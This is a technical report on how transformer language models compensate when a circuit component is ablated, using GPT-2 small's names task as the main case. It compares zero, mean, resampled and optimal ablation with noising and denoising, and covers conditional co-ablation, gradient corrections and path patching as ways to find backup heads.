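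The harder prompts added 10 connections when "Mary" appeared twice and 20 when she appeared three times, all starting from the extra mentions of her name. These connections make the answer worse. They cause the S-inhibition heads to treat "Mary" as a repeated name too and partly suppress her, which helps explain why the prompts are hard. Counting connections across the graded prompts would make them look like strong candidates for a backup, because they are absent from the ordinary circuit and grow in number with difficulty. A causal test therefore has to record the direction of an effect as well as its size to distinguish this kind of interference from a backup.

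The result is evidence against a new group of heads taking over on these prompts. It is less informative about the known backups, because the original 26 heads include the eight backup name movers. Those eight could have contributed much more on the hard prompts and the overlap between the circuits would still have been 100 per cent. Testing this would only require measuring the direct contributions of the name movers and the backup name movers on each kind of prompt. If the name movers contributed less on the hard prompts and the backups contributed more, that would be evidence that a difficult prompt can recruit the same heads as an ablation.

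Another odd result in the table is that the original circuit outperforms the full model on both harder kinds of prompt. To test a circuit by itself, the researchers replaced every path outside it with an average. The original circuit has no paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, so the averaging removed the information that her name was repeated. With only John's repetition left, the S-inhibition heads suppressed the right target. In the full model, several of the same heads attended about equally to the two repeated names. Because the averaging had made the prompts easy again, anyone who looked only at the isolated circuit might have wrongly concluded that it contained a powerful mechanism for hard prompts.

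## Choosing an ablation that does not hide or create a backup

On the prompts that repeat "Mary", replacing everything outside the circuit with its average erased the extra mentions of her name and made a hard task easy. Any ablation can go wrong in a similar way, because later layers respond to whatever replaces the missing output as well as to the loss. A bad replacement can make an unrelated component look like a backup, or hide a real backup by preserving so much of the original signal that the model has nothing to compensate for.

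### What goes in place of the missing output

Suppose that a head writes a single number, 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". The numbers are invented. Later layers always receive about 5 from this head, and only the difference from 5 indicates the right name. On a "Mary" prompt, an investigator could replace the 6 in four ways:

| Ablation | Replacement | Information left | Distance from normal |
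|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None, and the constant 5 has gone too | Far, since the head never writes 0 |
| Mean over both kinds of prompt | 5 | Whatever the averaged prompts have in common | Close, though the head never writes exactly 5 |
| Resample from another prompt | 4 or 6 | The other prompt's answer, right or wrong | Normal in itself, but it may clash with the rest of the prompt |
| Negative steering | −6 or lower | The reverse of the original signal | Furthest |

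Zeroing the head removes the constant 5 along with the answer. Later layers may use that constant on every prompt, perhaps as a sign that a name comes next. They were never trained without it, so their response to zeroing may have little to do with the lost answer. If one of them happens to raise the right name's logit, it will look like a backup. Zeroing also tends to shorten the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling can add to the apparent repair.

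*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats an argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing values with zeros or averages takes the model too far from states it can actually reach. They prefer values from other prompts. But *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) points out that the values inside a network nearly determine one another, so changing one almost always creates a combination that no prompt would produce.

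Investigators usually steer features negatively. They subtract more of the feature's direction than the model had written, which gives the feature a negative activation. In most sparse dictionaries activations are zero or positive, so no prompt could produce this state. Steering can also recruit components that would not respond if the feature were only removed. For example, the main compensating neuron that Ahmad and colleagues found in Llama began to help only when the core neurons had moved about halfway from neutral towards the wrong answer. An investigator would count it as a compensator only after steering that far.

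### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does harm. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing is harm from the replacement value, which may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one or may conflict with what other components have written.

Optimal ablation helps separate the harm caused by deleting a component's information from the harm caused by spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components. It replaces the component's output on every prompt with the same constant, chosen by gradient descent to do the least harm. Because a constant carries no information about the particular prompt, it deletes as much as zeros or a randomly resampled value would, so any extra harm from those replacements must come from spoofing.

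On the names task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median head or MLP layer's output with the optimal constant did 11 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 18 per cent as much as using values resampled from other prompts of the task, and 33 per cent as much as using its average. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods came from the replacement. However, the study measured damage across the model's whole output distribution. The logit margin may be less affected, because it ignores anything that changes both names' scores equally.

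The best of the usual methods replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with unrelated names. Using the optimal constant instead did 89 per cent as much damage, which suggests that matching the wording avoids most of the spoofing.

Optimal ablation also has a drawback for studying backups. It chooses the constant that gives the ablated model the best overall performance, including any help from later components, so it may select a value that is especially effective at triggering a backup. This is appropriate for measuring how well a model could perform without a component, but it can make a primary pathway look unimportant.

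### When an average leaves the answer in place

Replacing a head's output with its average removes only the information that varies across the averaged prompts. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads carry signals about the repeated name's position and identity, which add about 2.31 and 0.99 to the margin, respectively. Suppose an investigator averages these heads' outputs over prompts that all put the two names in the same order. The repeated name's position is then constant, so the average preserves the position signal and removes only the identity signal. The margin would fall from about 3.30 to 2.31, and the investigator might attribute the remaining 70 per cent to a backup when it actually comes from the position signal that the ablation left intact.

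In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zero and mean ablation gave different results for which head in layer 12 drives a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, the largest drop, but replacing head 3's output with its average raised the activation by 7 per cent. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14 per cent rise from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed.

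The experimenter blamed the unnatural state that zeroing creates. That may be right, but the averages came from the test sequences, which all ended in a repeated word. If head 3 does signal repetition, its average over those sequences would still signal it, and the feature would stay on. Averaging over sequences with no repeated words would help to decide between these explanations. The evidence connecting head 6 to a different feature is better, because that feature fell by about 30 per cent whether the experimenter zeroed or averaged the head.

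Zeroing components is usually harsher than replacing them with their averages. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to keep performing well when the rest were zeroed than when they were averaged. Some of those extra components may be needed only to supply the constants that zeroing removes.

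### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using pairs of prompts instead of zeros or averages. The model answers the clean prompt correctly. The corrupted prompt changes the fact the investigator wants to trace, such as which name occurs twice.

Noising means copying a component's output from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the right answer disappears, the component's clean output was necessary for it. Denoising means copying the clean output into the corrupted run, and that output was sufficient to restore the right answer if the answer returns.

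The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose that two components, A and B, feed a third. An AND gate needs both of them, an OR gate needs either, and an ADDER sums them, here with contributions of 2 and 1:

| A | B | AND output | OR output | ADDER output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

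Noising A and denoising B both produce the second row, where A is corrupted and B is clean. The investigator compares that row with the top row when noising and with the bottom row when denoising. For the AND gate, corrupting either input changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising misses both because restoring only one leaves the output at 0. For the OR gate, noising misses both inputs because corrupting only one leaves the output at 1, while denoising finds both because restoring either one raises the output from 0 to 1. Both methods find both inputs of the ADDER.

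Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. This fits saturating paths, where both components already carry the answer, but not a dormant backup, which has written nothing on the clean prompt. In the dormant arrangement from the start of this report, A contributes 2 to the margin, and B contributes 1.6 only if A is missing. Ablating A therefore lowers the margin by just 0.4. Denoising corrects this estimate, because restoring A's clean output in a corrupted run should bring back the full 2. But restoring B's clean output brings back nothing, so B still looks irrelevant. Measuring what B can do requires its output from a run without A.

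Denoising can also make a mechanism look smaller than it is. In Heimersheim and Nanda's invented example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output is enough to recover the answer, because the neuron computed that output using the word the head copied. The experiment therefore identifies the neuron but misses the head it depends on.

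The corrupted prompt can also create false compensation. If it makes "John" the right answer, the name movers' corrupted outputs will promote "John". The negative name movers suppress names that earlier heads promote, so they would probably push "John" down and raise the margin for "Mary". This would look like a response to removing "Mary", but it would be a response to inserting "John". A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names should avoid the problem.

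General damage to the model can also look like a partial restoration, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. For example, an intervention that merely scrambles the model may move a corrupted run's margin from −3 to 0. Checking each name's score separately shows whether the right name's score rose or the wrong name's score fell.

### Combining the two searches

Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising, so they tend to miss redundant connections. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three of these methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and permanently drops those with little effect. EAP estimates every connection's effect from gradients, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep.

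With noising alone, ACDC drops whichever input of an OR gate it tests first, because the second still supports the output. It then has to keep the second. EdgePruning also tends to keep only one, because adding the other would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. EAP misses both, because it estimates the effect of each with the other intact.

In the combined version, ACDC drops a connection only if the sum of its noising and denoising effects falls below a threshold. For EAP, the researchers add the two gradient estimates, and for EdgePruning they average two separately learned masks. They then assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDERs.

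The researchers tested the methods on GPT-2 small with three tasks: the names task, completing a year range such as "from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, by deleting each circuit from the model. Deleting the combined circuits did clearly more damage than deleting the noising-only ones, especially with EAP. The noising-only circuits had therefore missed more of the working mechanism.

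Chen and colleagues give no overall figure for how much the standard methods miss. In the ACDC circuits, AND, OR and ADDER connections were about equally common, which suggests that noising alone missed roughly a third. This estimate is loose because the researchers kept the noising and denoising circuits about equal in size, so the number of connections found only by noising had to be close to the number found only by denoising, whatever the model contains. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections.

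The combined searches also gave more stable results. With EdgePruning on the names task, pairs of 1,000-connection circuits found from different random seeds differed by about 90 more connections, on average, when the search used only noising than when it was combined. This would be expected if the standard search chooses arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. For ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the standard ones, so measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the improvement.

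The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head, and several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. The three name movers were joined at the output by an ADDER gate. The method seems good at finding redundancy among heads that are all active. It is poorly suited to finding backups that take over from the name movers, because it saves every clean output from the intact model.

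### How far faithfulness scores move

Researchers also test a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it, and here too the ablation method affects the result. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then retested the names circuit, which had originally recovered 87 per cent of the model's margin.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
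|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use values from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, including positions where the circuit uses a head | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The original study described its circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested that description most directly, the median score was well over 100 per cent, so the isolated circuit outperformed the full model on a typical prompt. The circuit had not changed, but a researcher who saw this score first might have looked for missing components that lower the margin.

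The order of averaging matters most when some margins are small. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 85 per cent. Averaging the two prompts' separate scores, 75 and 500 per cent, gives 288 per cent. Hard prompts have small margins by design, so a few of them could dominate an average of separate scores. On the real names prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

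Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the positions intact, but essential under zeroing, which destroys them. All three search methods tested recovered the correct circuit perfectly when that circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. For example, zeroing can be used to study how the model produces a name at all, and averaging over similar prompts to study how it chooses the right one.

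More recent evidence is more reassuring for large interventions. Li and Subramani zeroed whole task circuits in five models, then repeated the experiment by replacing activations with their averages. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. But they used the same circuits for both ablations, so the result does not show that the two methods would select the same components. It is also weak evidence about single heads, where modest compensation can change the conclusion.

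### Matching the ablation to the question

| Question | Suitable ablation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this component for the fact that differs between two prompts? | Noising | Missing redundant components |
| Is the component's clean output enough to restore the answer? | Denoising | Missing AND inputs and dormant backups |
| Does the model need the component's task-specific information? | Mean, over prompts that vary that information | Leaving the signal in the average |
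| Does the model need anything that the component writes? | Zero | Provoking an unrelated response |
| How well could the model do without the component? | Optimal constant | Understating a pathway that has a backup |
| How does a later component respond as a feature weakens? | Scaling the feature down to zero | Reversing the signal by going further |

Noising with a closely matched prompt is a sensible default for testing the primary pathway. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, uses noising by default and suggests zeroing when there is no matched pair. On open-ended tasks, where matched prompts are hard to write, substituting the average activation over varied text may be a better fallback than zeroing.

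A claimed backup should respond to at least two kinds of ablation with different weaknesses, because each kind can produce a false result in its own way. Zeroing and strong negative steering both push the model into unnatural states, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Zeroing and noising make a better pair, since zeroing removes the component's constant output and noising largely preserves it. The backup name movers pass this kind of test. The original study found them using averages over three-name prompts, and when Gong and colleagues used zeros, removing the name movers and the backups together still did far more damage than expected from removing each group separately.

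If a component responds when a head's output is zeroed but not when it is replaced with its average, the average may still contain the answer. One way to check is to recalculate the average over prompts that lack the relevant fact. If the component still does not respond, zeroing other heads that cause about as much damage will show whether it reacts to any large disturbance.

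## Searching for backups after the primary pathway is removed

After identifying a primary pathway and choosing how to ablate it, an investigator looks for the components that take over. Gong and colleagues use a toy model to show that searching only the intact model can miss a backup completely. That search would take the least compute, since one run and one set of gradients can score every component at once.

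### Why a backup can look irrelevant

In the toy model, the strength of the answer is

q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 with the primary pathway present and 0 without it, and b is the backup's output, which is 1 unless the investigator ablates it.

| Primary pathway | Backup | Strength of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 1 |
| Present | Ablated | 1 |
| Removed | Present | 1 |
| Removed | Ablated | 0 |

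While the primary pathway is present, ablating the backup changes nothing. The gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in b, is 1 − q, so it is also zero. An irrelevant component that outputs 1 but has no connection to the answer would have the same output, ablation effect and gradient as the backup. Any score calculated from only those three quantities must therefore rank the two equally, even if it is averaged over more prompts. Once the primary pathway is removed, ablating the backup lowers the answer from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still changes nothing.

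The table is symmetric between the primary pathway and the backup, so strictly it describes an OR gate with two saturating paths, not a dormant backup. Ablating a dormant backup in the intact model also has no effect, and methods that multiply the gradient by the component's output still score it near zero. The gradient alone may be large, because any output from the component would change the answer, but this is also true of many inactive components that are not backups.

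The argument does not cover every measurement of the intact model. Weights, attention patterns and correlations between components can contain information that those three quantities lack.

### Measuring each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures every candidate with the primary pathway present and again with it removed:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
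2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set together and record the logits, which become the new reference.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate again and record the change from the new reference.
5. Convert every change into a single number for its size, and rank the candidates by how much that size grew.

For a candidate u and a primary set S, the score is

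growth(u) = size(effect of u with S removed) − size(effect of u with S present)

The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Adding the same amount to every logit has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small effects, half this variance approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted probabilities have moved. The method averages the size over prompts and uses the same weights before and after the removal, so an effect cannot appear to grow just because the weights changed.

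Computing the score requires no gradients and no labelled right or wrong answer. In addition to the intact run, it takes one run for the removal and two for each candidate. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers, so scoring them all takes 283 additional runs. A search through 3,000 sparse features would take 6,001. On one GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

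### An example with two candidates

Suppose the next token can only be "Mary", with probability 0.9, or "John", with probability 0.1. The size of an effect is then 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) times the square of the change in the margin. This example uses invented margin losses for two candidates, a backup and a general-purpose head that matters equally in both states.

| Candidate | Margin loss, primary present | Size | Margin loss, primary removed | Size | Growth |
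|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.1 | 0.0009 | 1.0 | 0.0900 | 0.0891 |
| General-purpose head | 1.2 | 0.1296 | 1.2 | 0.1296 | 0 |

The general-purpose head has the larger effect both before and after the primary pathway is removed, so the backup ranks first only when heads are ranked by how much their effect grows after the removal.

Squaring the changes favours heads that already matter. A head whose effect on the margin rises from 1.0 to 1.2 has a growth of 0.0396, while a head that rises from 0 to 0.6 has a growth of only 0.0324. Dividing the new size by the original would avoid this, but the ratio becomes unstable when the original effect is close to zero. Squaring also discards the direction of the effect, so a head that harms the right answer more after the removal scores as highly as one that helps it more. An investigator has to check the direction separately.

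### What the growth adds up

The change in a candidate's effect can also be expressed exactly in terms of interactions. The interaction between two components is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. If removing A causes a loss of 0.4, removing B causes none and removing both causes a loss of 2, their interaction is 1.6. A three-way interaction is the loss from removing all three components minus the three single losses and the three pair interactions, and larger groups follow the same pattern.

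Gong and colleagues prove that

effect of u with S removed − effect of u with S present = sum of I(u, R) over every non-empty subset R of S

where I(u, R) is the interaction of u with all the members of R together. With the three name movers as S, the sum contains three pair interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Two measurements give the total of all seven without calculating any of them.

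Interactions among three or more heads can matter even when every pair interaction is zero. For example, a model might have three interchangeable heads, any one of which is enough to give a margin of 2. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the margin, so every single-head loss and every pair interaction is zero. Removing all three lowers the margin by 2. A search through pairs would miss this redundancy, but an investigator who treats two of the heads as the primary set and removes them will find that removing the third then lowers the margin by 2.

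The theorem is arithmetic and holds for any system of removable parts, so it does not show how common backups are. The interactions can also cancel. If a candidate backs up one primary head and works through another, its effect might grow by 0.5 when the investigator removes the first head and shrink by 0.5 when the investigator also removes the second, leaving no net change. Zero growth therefore does not prove that a candidate is independent of the primary set.

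### How well it finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the names task in GPT-2 small. They zeroed the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight documented backups fell. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the rest. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

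They compared ablation with two gradient-based estimates of its effect. The first, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient at a component by the change an intervention would make there. The second adds GradDrop, a correction that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AtP* for cases where a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

| How the effect is measured | Primary present | Primary removed | Difference between the two |
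|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

The bottom right figure is for conditional co-ablation. It is well above 0.665, the best result from any score of this type in the intact model, and above the 0.758 from the size of the effect after removal alone. Taking the difference between the two states improves every method in the table, and GradDrop then does almost as well as ablation, so most of the gain comes from comparing the states and much less from how the effects are measured. Weighting the tokens by probability also helps modestly, since an unweighted measure of size reached 0.905. A version restricted to pair interactions reached 0.927 but needed 567 runs, so larger groups added little on this task. The method needs few prompts, with an AUC of 0.931 from 16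 prompts and 0.941 from the full 96.

All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a ranking that put every head in those layers above every other head, in random order within each group, would have an AUC of about 0.91. The reported 0.941 is only slightly higher. A fairer test ranks only the heads in those three layers. On that test, conditional co-ablation scored 0.909 and single ablation 0.691, so conditional co-ablation does distinguish the backups from other heads in the same layers.

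A high AUC also does not mean that the top-ranked heads are all backups. Only four of the method's top eight heads are documented backups, and its top 20 includes six of the eight documented backups. Its average precision was 0.557. This measure takes the share of backups among the heads ranked at or above each backup, then averages those shares. That is far above the 0.098 for GradDrop in the intact model, but an investigator should still expect about half of a shortlist to be heads that nobody has documented as backups. Some of those may be real backups, since the original list is incomplete. The ratio of the two sizes, which does not favour heads that already matter, put between five and six documented backups in the top eight on average. Its AUC of 0.984 was also higher, although the difference was not statistically significant.

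The documented labels might also favour conditional co-ablation, because the original researchers found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore tested it on the five weak name-copying heads that they had identified from the intact model alone. It scored 0.983 on these heads, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so its advantage does not depend on how the original researchers chose their labels.

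Simpler measures do well on this task when the investigator knows what the backups do. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution to the margin after the removal gives an AUC of 0.971 and an average precision of 0.620. The high score is partly explained by the measure's close resemblance to how the original researchers chose the backups. The measure also takes much less compute, because one run of each version of the model gives the direct contributions of all the heads. The top eight heads in this ranking repeatedly included the negative name mover 10.7, whose contribution also rises after the removal. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name in the intact model gives an AUC of 0.96 without any ablation. Conditional co-ablation is more useful when the task has no obvious pair of competing answers, or when the backup might affect the answer only through other components.

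### Removing the wrong heads and fixing the normalisation

The backups do not respond to just any disturbance of similar size. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing 16 sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the name movers in effect on the output, margin loss and depth. With these sets removed, the AUC for the documented backups averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with about 0.94 on the same prompts with the name movers removed.

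Removing the name movers lowers the margin by only about 0.28, so the matched sets have equally mild effects, and this control provides little evidence about more damaging interventions. Removing either the induction heads or the S-inhibition heads lowers the margin by about 1.3. The AUC was 0.359 for the induction heads and 0.688 for the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads may have the higher AUC because they direct the name movers, so removing them also partly disables the primary pathway.

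The method works better when the primary set is missing some heads than when it includes unrelated ones. The AUC was still 0.94 with only one name mover removed, and 0.97 with two. Removing unrelated heads along with all three name movers lowered it to 0.92 with one extra head and to 0.74 with four. An investigator who is unsure which heads belong to the primary pathway should therefore start with the few that have the best evidence.

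The final rescaling is another possible source of false growth, so Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with every normalisation layer fixed at its scale from the intact run. The AUC rose to 0.983. The documented backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had obscured the difference between the groups, so fixing the normalisation is a sensible default.

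The result also holds for other replacement values. The AUC was 0.974 when the researchers replaced head outputs with averages, and 0.961 when they used values from other prompts. Zeroing gave the lowest AUC of the four kinds of ablation they tried.

### Weaker results on other mechanisms

Documented backups exist only for this task, so Gong and colleagues needed a different standard for other tasks. They removed a primary set, fixed each remaining head in turn at the output it had in the intact model, and recorded how much further the behaviour declined. If a head had been compensating, fixing its output should cause a large decline. They used four primary sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), each with three forms of prompt, and compared the heads' ranking by growth with their ranking by measured repair.

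| Primary set removed | Average rank correlation with measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.204 |
| Induction heads | 0.193 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.030 |

The correlation between the two rankings was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.123 (95 per cent interval 0.047 to 0.201), which means one ranking accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the variance in the other. Many heads probably do almost no repair, so their order is mostly noise, which would lower the correlation even if the method put the right heads at the top. The correlation is still too low to treat growth as a measure of how much repair each head does, so growth is better used to choose a shortlist of heads for direct tests.

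Conditional co-ablation showed no clear advantage over searching the intact model in a comparison on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads, used each method to choose ten more, and measured how much worse the model predicted repeated text without all fourteen. Removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than removing random ones in every model. Averaged across model families, the damage was 6.7 times that of random choices, compared with 6.9 times for GradDrop in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation did better in five of the eight models and GradDrop in three. But the test measures damage from heads that were already important as well as those that became important, so a method could score well without finding any backups.

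Conditional co-ablation also requires the primary set as an input. An investigator who has overlooked the primary pathway because a backup hides its importance will not know what to remove.

### Correcting gradients for compensation

GradDrop can help find a primary component of this kind. Suppose a head adds 1 to the margin, but removing it makes a later layer contribute 0.9 more, so the total loss is only 0.1. A gradient estimate of that loss is the difference between two large effects, so a small error in either can nearly eliminate it. Overestimating the compensation by 10 per cent, for instance, shrinks the estimate from 0.1 to 0.01. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the compensating layer, the estimate shows the head's full contribution of 1. The method takes one backward pass per layer.

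Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop to estimate the effect of replacing one component at a time, and they suggest it only partly corrects for later compensation. GradDrop cannot reveal the backup in the toy model at all, because blocking gradients leaves the model's activity unchanged, so q is still 1 and the gradient at the backup is still zero.

The same paper describes a check for missed components that might work better for backups. It replaces random subsets of components, each included with probability p, and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. If components interact only in pairs, the expected difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with the others. Kramár and colleagues treat the extra term as a bias, but it could reveal a backup without anyone first identifying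 the primary pathway. A dormant backup with no effect of its own and an interaction of 1.6 would score 0.16 at p = 0.1. The signal would be fainter for a larger primary set. At p = 0.1, only one subset in a thousand would contain all three name movers, so most of the signal would have to come from the backup responding when only some of them are replaced.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, deal with redundancy inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking one token shifts its weight to the others. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and carry the same information, blocking either one leaves the head's output unchanged. The gradient fails for the same reason. For token j it is

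gradient at j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s is the attention weight on each token, g is how much the answer depends on that weight, and the sum runs over the other tokens. If all the tokens with substantial weight are equally useful, the differences between them are zero and the gradient almost disappears.

Their method, GIM, recalculates the attention weights during the backward pass to spread them more evenly. For example, if the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the first two tokens are equally useful (g = 1) while the third is useless (g = 0), the gradient for either useful token is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. With GIM's usual setting, the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, and the gradient rises to about 0.04, ignoring a constant factor. GIM also holds the normalisation fixed and corrects for double counting where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the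 same input.

Edin and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in every input they tested. On a public benchmark for locating circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the circuits preserve the model's performance, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task. The two methods did about equally well on the benchmark's other measure. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an intervention always affects all the interchangeable tokens together. GIM can also miss a head that responds only after another is removed, because its correction applies to tokens that a head is already attending to.

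### Looking for redundant groups

Another approach is to find groups of components that behave alike and ablate each group. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, recorded how sharply each head focused its attention on each of 2,000 examples, clustered heads that tended to focus sharply on the same examples, and compared ablating a cluster with ablating five random sets of the same size. In OLMo 1B, ablating a cluster of five heads in the first layer raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for the random sets. In all four tests on two ordinary models, ablating the cluster raised the loss more than ablating random sets did. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, ablating the cluster improved the predictions.

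Xu therefore treats a cluster only as a hypothesis. Heads may be active together because they jointly do a job, because they receive the same input but contribute redundantly, or because the rest of the network cancels what they write. The clustering also depends partly on prior knowledge, because Xu used known types of head to choose the number of clusters and which cluster to test.

On the names task, Gong and colleagues used a related measure to find backups without removing anything. They ranked heads by how closely the size of their output followed that of the name movers from prompt to prompt, and reached an AUC of 0.93. Much of that score reflects the heads' depth, since the AUC falls to 0.776 when only heads in the last three layers are compared. The measure works only because these backups are partly active in the intact model, so it could not find a backup that is inactive there.

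Ablating components in groups can also show how much redundancy single ablations miss. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient scores with the measured effects of ablation on two algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting sequences. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Early components had high gradient scores but seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing them together did 14 times as much damage as predicted from the single ablations. The gradient scores may therefore be more accurate than the single ablations suggested, although 14 times a very small loss can still be small. Joint ablation also does not show which component replaces which.

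In information theory, information is redundant if either of two components supplies it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. A single score can hide these relationships, because a component that is redundant with one partner and synergistic with another may appear to have no interactions overall. *Stochastic Hi-Fi*, the method in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), instead gives each feature separate values for its unique, redundant and synergistic contributions, based on how interventions change the model's loss.

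*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes rankings of attention heads by redundancy and synergy that use only pairs of heads, because a full information decomposition over all the heads is intractable. Such a ranking could miss a backup that becomes important only after two or more primary heads are removed.

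## Tracing the route from the prompt to the answer through the backup

A search after ablation can identify backup components, such as the eight backup name movers, but it does not show where they get the right answer. If the primary pathway and the backup both depend on the same earlier heads, the backup can make up for the loss of the primary heads but not for a mistake in those earlier heads, such as one caused by a confusing prompt. An investigator therefore has to trace the connections into the backup as well as its effect on the output.

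### Changing what one receiver sees

Ablating a component changes its output for every later component at once. Path patching changes it for only one of them. The investigator chooses a sender, a receiver, an original prompt and a counterfactual prompt that lacks the relevant information. *Interpretability in the Wild* used four runs:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the sender's output.
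2. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's counterfactual output in place and every other head held at its original output. Save the input that now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, and let everything after it respond normally.

The fall in the margin in the last run measures how much the connection matters. The receiver can be the final residual stream, as in the search that found the name movers, or a single input to a head, such as its query. The MLPs respond normally in step 3, so the measured connection includes any effect that passes through an MLP between the two heads.

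Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method from single connections to any set of complete paths from input to output. In a two-layer network whose layers add to a running total, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each copy its own label produces

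f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether the second layer uses what the first layer wrote, the investigator replaces x₃ with the counterfactual input and leaves the other three copies unchanged.

### Two routes from one early component

In this invented example, an early component E identifies the right answer and passes it to a primary component P and a backup B. E's output e is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. P contributes p = 2e to the margin. B contributes 1.6e − 0.8p, or 0 if that is negative, so it adds nothing while P is working. E affects the answer by three routes, which go through P alone, through B alone, and through P and then B.

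| Route that carries the counterfactual value | Margin lost, intact model | Margin lost, P already removed |
|---|---|---|
| E → P → answer | 2 | 0 |
| E → B → answer | 0 | 1.6 |
| E → P → B → answer | −1.6 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1.6 |

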